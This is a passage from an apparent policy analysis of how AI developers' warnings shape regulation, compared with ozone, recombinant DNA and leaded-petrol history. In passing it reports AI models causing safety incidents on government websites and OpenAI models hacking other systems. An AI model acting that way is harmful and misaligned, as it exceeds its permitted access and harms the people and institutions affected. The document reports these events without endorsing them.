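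The suspicion extends beyond opponents of regulation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are spending money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks uses the capture objection as a reason to do less, while Karpf and Noah see it as a reason for the government to write the rules itself.

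Each company's proposal suits its position. Anthropic, which Karpf regards as the leader, proposed that every developer wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next, which would keep a company that is four months ahead roughly four months ahead. OpenAI proposed a limit on how capable models may become, which would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. This proves nothing about motives, since people can sincerely favour a plan that also helps them, but a legislator would be wise to notice it.

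Regulatory capture would not necessarily lengthen the policy lag. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that some laws pass because two very different groups want them, such as Sunday bans on alcohol sales, which pleased both Baptists and bootleggers. Safety campaigners and large developers could form a similar coalition and might get an AI law passed faster than either could alone, at the risk that it would be the version the developers wanted.

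A draft bill from Anthropic made that danger more concrete. The company shared it with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had opposed in the absence of rigorous federal rules, and it defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company shows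 what it would settle for when it circulates a bill.

Critics were a little unfair about the death toll, since California's law, which many of them support, uses a similar figure. The timing did more damage, because Amodei had told the public in September that development must slow, and a month later lawmakers could read a bill from his company that would not slow it. A senior Anthropic official then withdrew parts of the draft, which Curi reports only increased distrust in Washington.

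### Why they keep building

When an executive calls AI dangerous, the simplest reply is to ask why the company hasn't stopped. The headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that nobody seems willing to slow the race. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei gave part of the answer in January, when he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

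Wanting a rule for everyone is consistent with declining to follow it alone. A steelmaker can support a carbon tax and keep burning coal until the tax takes effect. Amodei also never claimed that development should stop. In his November essay, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He argues that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices, for instance by recruiting people who care about those practices.

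He admits that this strategy has a drawback, because a leading company also speeds up the field. A sceptical senator cannot tell whether the good influence outweighs the acceleration, and the person assuring them that it does runs the company. Climate scientists such as Hansen had an easier time because they were not selling coal, though opponents sometimes mocked them for flying to conferences.

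### Control over evidence and staff

Companies that warn about their own products also decide what the public learns about them, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Amodei concedes this in his September essay, writing of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy is to let outsiders in, and Anthropic has granted evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

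An episode in October showed how quickly selective disclosure can make officials distrust a warning. Amodei attended Trump's gathering in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents on government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies as soon as it finished its reviews. That may well be true, but the officials had just heard the company explain why AI was dangerous.

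Employees can correct a company's account only if they are free to speak. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. The company apologised and dropped the terms. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other systems, according to Basu.

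On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts.

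Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak even when the leaker works on safety. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened, and anyone at OpenAI in contact with an outside evaluator now has a reason to be careful.

Climate scientists faced pressure from their employers too. In 1989 the White House budget office edited Hansen's planned testimony to make it sound less certain. He told the senators, the story made the front pages, and he stayed at NASA until he retired in 2013. As a public employee with job protection, he could embarrass the government and keep his job. California's AI law protects some whistleblowers, but most of the people who know frontier models best work for private companies that can dismiss them more easily.

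### Money for and against rules

The industry's political spending has mostly favoured light regulation. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate groups for state elections. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is roughly a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised.

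Political donations make some of the warnings harder to interpret. Brockman signed OpenAI's November call for limits on superintelligence, and he and his wife were among Leading the Future's largest donors in 2025. He may have changed his mind, or he may see no conflict, since the group says it wants one national framework in place of many state laws. Supporters of regulation have financial ties too. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) urged Congress to listen to the companies' warnings, and Carson, a former congressman, helps lead the group that received Anthropic's donation.

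The AI industry is split over regulation, whereas an oil company that broke with its industry on climate policy in the 1980s and 1990s had few others to join. A legislator who wants to regulate AI can now cite one large developer against another. But divided companies also bring Congress competing bills. By October, members had the FRONTIER Act, several kill-switch bills, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and Anthropic's draft. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the Cato Institute, weighs the good and bad points of Cantwell's framework.

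### A lawsuit over talk of slowing down

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

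The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour alone is not enough to show an agreement. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would harm their competitors.

A private agreement to slow down would be far riskier, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The justices said that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was too dangerous. Courts would probably give the same answer to AI companies that agreed to delay new models.

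Few people outside the AI companies want to relax antitrust law for them. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The present law therefore gives companies a good reason to ask for binding rules, though they can also use it as an excuse not to slow down together until they get them.

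### Have the warnings brought rules any sooner?

The September and November appeals are too recent to judge, since Congress rarely passes substantial legislation in eleven weeks. But insiders have been warning for much longer. In May 2023, Altman asked senators for an agency to license powerful models and signed the extinction statement along with Amodei and Hassabis. Three and a half years later, there is still no binding federal rule on frontier developers.

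The companies did not push steadily for regulation during those years. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The record therefore cannot show what a consistent industry campaign would achieve. It is also hard to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the events that prompted them, because the July statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach and lawmakers were reacting to both.

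Climate policy offers one fairly close parallel. In January 2007 ten large companies, including BP, General Electric and Duke Energy, joined environmental groups to ask Congress for a mandatory cap on emissions. In June 2009 the House passed a bill with such a cap by 219 votes to 212, the only time either chamber has approved a national cap. The bill gave away most of the permits at first to keep companies' support. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the coalition in February 2010. Industry support had taken the bill further than any earlier one, but the Senate was divided, and its leaders abandoned the effort that summer. The political scientist Theda Skocpol later argued that the campaign had relied too much on bargaining among insiders and too little on organising voters.

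The state laws that passed were ones that at least some large developers could accept. Newsom vetoed the bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and signed the one that Anthropic backed. The bills differed in other ways, and two cases prove little, but the pattern is what we would expect if companies' support affects which rules pass more than how soon they pass.

The warnings have most clearly influenced what politicians discuss. Recursive self-improvement was a specialist term until Anthropic and the July signatories made it their main concern, and by late November Senator Van Hollen was promising to ban some forms of it. If the new Senate writes a stricter bill than the draft Anthropic circulated, the companies' warnings will have had more effect than their lobbying.

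## Did policy come faster for older risks that resembled AI?

Three older risks share some of the features that set AI apart from climate change, and governments handled them at very different speeds. The United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer four years after the first warning. Biologists in American laboratories had rules for gene-splicing experiments within three years. But US regulators took 48 years to begin removing lead from petrol, although one company dominated the supply of the additive and lead was a known poison. The five differences explain the variation in speed rather poorly. The cost of acting and who would have lost money explain more of it.

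### Ozone: a ban before anyone found the hole

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as coolants in refrigerators and as propellants in spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

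Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, and an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative".

The public and Congress acted anyway. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) recounts that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer, a standard that did not require proof of harm. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Scientists did not report the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until 1985.

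Casper and colleagues count ozone among the debates in which an industry spread doubt to delay regulation. The aerosol ban suggests that such a campaign is not enough to delay a cheap rule for long.

Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, calls the early restrictions on CFC aerosols "zero-cost", because a pump-action spray did the same job. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foams and solvents. When the EPA proposed a freeze on these uses in 1980, American industry blocked it. Manufacturers had begun to look for substitutes, but they stopped around 1981, when they estimated that the new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

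The contrast between spray cans and refrigerators is the best evidence in any of these cases that cost matters. The chemicals, the producers, the scientific theory and the harm were the same, so none of the five differences can explain why one rule passed and the other failed. But two other things changed in those years. Ronald Reagan, who was reluctant to regulate, took office in January 1981, and the science came to look less certain. Sunstein reports that by 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks were saying they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

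### Why governments agreed the Montreal Protocol

In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, at no further cost to itself. The European Community refused. Britain was among the firmest opponents, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a large CFC producer. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and in September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. It took effect in January 1989, 15 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

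Sunstein attributes American support mainly to a calculation of national interest. The EPA estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country took part, the benefits would be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, so the United States had reason to act alone. In prominent analyses of Kyoto, by contrast, the costs to the United States exceeded the benefits.

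These figures cover damage up to 2165 and depend on the weight given to the distant future. Sunstein accepts that the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. Action by the United States alone would also have done little more than delay the damage. The projections put global ozone loss by 2100 at 50 percent with no controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent under the protocol.

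The small number of CFC producers helped, because the same companies could expect to sell the replacements. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how the chemical industry first opposed a binding agreement and later supported it. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few others the prospect of better markets. The limits had to be international because competitors abroad could otherwise have kept selling the cheaper CFCs.

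The evidence is less clear on how far the replacements had got by 1987. Sunstein thinks American producers had already made significant progress. Dugoua tested this by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and comparing them with counts for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A second method gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 percent, respectively. The number of patents climbed gradually, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as governments signed.

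Dugoua's evidence is more convincing than the usual story that substitutes were already available. In 1987, DuPont had only a reasonable expectation that it could make them at a tolerable price. A household refrigerator contained well under a kilogram of coolant, so even a fivefold increase in the coolant's price would have added only a few dollars, apart from the expense of redesigning the machine. Once the protocol had created a market, research brought the costs down, and in 1990 governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out.

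The science still mattered, particularly to the timing. The discovery of the ozone hole and a large international assessment in 1986 came just before DuPont changed its position, and the cost of substitutes doesn't explain why it changed then. But scientists did not firmly attribute the hole to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the treaty. Public alarm may have mattered less than people remember. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems.

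### Recombinant DNA: quick rules but no federal law

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing experiments that could have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

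By June 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made such splicing much easier. Scientists at a conference that month voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and published their letter. In July 1974 a group led by Berg asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

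In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. Four or five voted against. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required bacteria weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

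This case resembles AI more closely than the other two. The warning was based on reasoning about what might happen, an accident was possible at any time, and one escaped organism might have caused a disaster. The warning also came from people who were doing the research. If those features produce fast policy, the three years between the 1973 letter and the guidelines are encouraging.

However, the guidelines were not binding rules in the sense used here. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, stresses this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, but it had no power over anyone who didn't take its money. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978 that private companies could do the same experiments without restriction.

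Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, and passed none of them. Scientists and their organisations had lobbied hard against the bills. The people who had raised the alarm in 1974 did not want legislators to act on it, which is a reason to doubt that warnings from AI developers will lead smoothly to a statute. In the one clear exception, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in February 1977 that was slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, as Time's *Doomsday* reported.

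Congress also lost interest because the danger began to seem smaller. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists helped persuade biologists that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. By 1982, many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and the NIH had relaxed its guidelines several times. Evidence about AI has so far made the danger seem larger, since models in recent tests have done some of the things that theorists warned about.

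Even the NIH's voluntary guidelines were slow to change. Fredrickson writes that within six months they clearly needed revision, but the new version did not take effect until January 1979. The NIH had not included a procedure for amending them, and opponents of the research challenged every step. A delay of two and a half years would seriously hamper an AI regulator that had to update its tests every few months.

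Above all, researchers lost little by pausing. In 1974 no company was selling a product made with recombinant DNA. There was some commercial interest, since Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, but researchers mainly lost about seven months of work. A frontier AI developer that stopped for seven months today would, at METR's rate, fall almost two doublings behind a rival that carried on. It also raises its money from investors, so a government cannot control it by threatening to withhold a grant.

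### Leaded petrol: one supplier and a 48-year lag

In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon set up a joint company, Ethyl, to sell it. In 1924, workers who made the additive began to hallucinate, and several died.

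Rosner (2026) points out that lead was already a known industrial poison that attacked the nervous system. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces the public controversy over leaded gasoline to the 1920s, although most health experts of the 1980s thought it had begun in the 1970s. In May 1925, Ethyl suspended sales and the US Public Health Service called a conference.

Public health scientists warned about the effects of spreading lead through every city. The industry replied that ordinary drivers were in no danger because petrol diluted the additive more than a thousand times. A government committee then spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926. Rosner and Markowitz argue that officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazards to protect the growing car and petrochemical industries. For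 decades afterwards, the companies that sold the product paid for most of the research on its hazards.

The EPA issued its first rules to reduce lead in petrol in 1973. In 1986, Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, according to Our World in Data. The last stocks, in Algeria, ran out in July 2021 (UNEP 2021), 96 years after the conference in Washington.

Leaded petrol was hard to regulate even though it came from few sources. Ethyl controlled the American market for its first two decades, and a government could have ended the problem by closing a handful of plants. But the company had a great deal to lose and powerful owners, which gave it the motive and means to resist regulation, much as Olson's theory would predict.

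Leaded petrol also shows that a substitute is not enough by itself. Alcohol blended with petrol also prevents knocking, and General Motors' own engineers had tested it. But a tank needed far more alcohol than tetraethyl lead, and anyone could distil alcohol, whereas Ethyl held patents on its additive. Ethyl could only lose from replacing lead, while DuPont could hope to profit from replacing CFCs.

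By 1973, new limits on exhaust fumes were pushing car makers towards catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol. Better evidence of harm at low doses had also appeared in the 1960s, so the car makers' change of side was not the only reason for the rules on lead. But it seems unlikely that the rules would have come in 1973 if General Motors had still been earning money from every gallon.

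### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with climate change and AI. The climate lag starts with the Charney report, and the AI lag starts with the 2023 statement on extinction.

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Leaded petrol | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the warning | Chemical theory | Reasoning about new experiments | Known poison, deaths of workers | Measured mechanism and models | Theory, later tests of models |
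| Onset | Decades | Possibly immediate | Immediate for workers, gradual for the public | Decades | Years, on many forecasts |
| Form of harm | Mostly cumulative | Threshold | Cumulative | Mostly cumulative | Threshold for loss of control, either for misuse |
| Number of sources | A few producers | Many laboratories, one main funder | One main supplier | Billions of users, fewer than 200 large producers | About five frontier developers |
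| Place of the warners | Universities | Inside the field | Mostly universities and public health | Mostly universities and government | Largely inside the industry |
| Cost of acting | Very low for aerosols, moderate for other uses | Low | High for the supplier | High | Low for disclosure, possibly high for limits |
| Lag | 4 years to the US aerosol ban, 15 to the Montreal limits | 3 years to guidelines, no federal statute | 48 years to the first US limits | 26 years to the Kyoto limits | 3 years to California's law, no federal law |

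Stronger evidence did not bring faster rules. The scientists at Asilomar had no evidence of harm, while the officials who let leaded petrol back on sale knew that it had killed people. Those officials had a partial defense, because factory deaths did not prove that exhaust fumes were dangerous. But the evidence for the ozone theory in 1978 was no stronger than the evidence against lead in 1925.

How soon a danger arrives and how few sources it has seem to predict the speed of policy just as poorly. Lead poisoned people immediately but had the longest lag, while ozone depletion threatened people decades later and led to a ban in four years. The lags differed this much even though CFCs and leaded petrol both came from a few large companies. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the three older cases with threshold harm or warnings from insiders, so we cannot tell which of those features sped up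 policy, if either did.

Cost fits the pattern better. Governments or funders acted within a few years when restraint was cheap, and took decades when it threatened a valuable business. This reasoning may be circular, because people tend to call a rule cheap once it has passed. DuPont did not describe CFC limits as cheap in the 1970s. The comparison between spray cans and refrigerators is less vulnerable to this objection, because it was already clear in 1978 that a pump could replace an aerosol.

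### How much can three cases show?

Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and these three cases cover three of those combinations. Cost also overlaps with the other features. For example, recombinant DNA was new, so few companies had invested in it and the warning rested on theory.

Hindsight also shapes the choice of cases. Writers on AI often mention Montreal, Asilomar and leaded petrol because the first two are famous as successes and the third as a failure. The answer is different for nuclear weapons, which shared some of AI's features. Physicists inside the programme warned about them, only one country could build them at first, and the harm would be sudden and vast. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Congress put American nuclear technology under strict federal control. But the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, and governments did not agree on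 the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. On that evidence, a risk with AI's features can lead to a quick domestic law and a slow treaty.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ a lot. It can provide concepts, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But using an analogy to predict how long policy will be delayed requires the two cases to share the causes of delay.

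With those reservations, cheap substitutes and weak commercial stakes probably explain more of the variation than the five differences do. That is a reason to doubt that AI will face strict limits soon. Frontier developers have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did, and no product gives their customers the same abilities without the risk.

It also fits what legislators have done so far. They passed disclosure rules quickly, as American regulators did with spray can rules, and have left the expensive part for later. But this comparison makes the AI laws look better than they should, because the 1978 ban cut American production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95 percent, and nobody can point to a comparable reduction in AI risk.

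The Montreal Protocol suggests a possible way around the problem. Its first limits created a market for substitutes, which made stricter limits affordable. A law that required developers to show they could control a model before training a stronger one might create a similar market for safety research. Developers with the best methods would then gain from strict rules, as DuPont did, though their rivals would probably object that this was regulatory capture. But by 1987 chemists had known for decades which molecules to try as substitutes, and nobody has an equivalent list of methods for controlling advanced AI.
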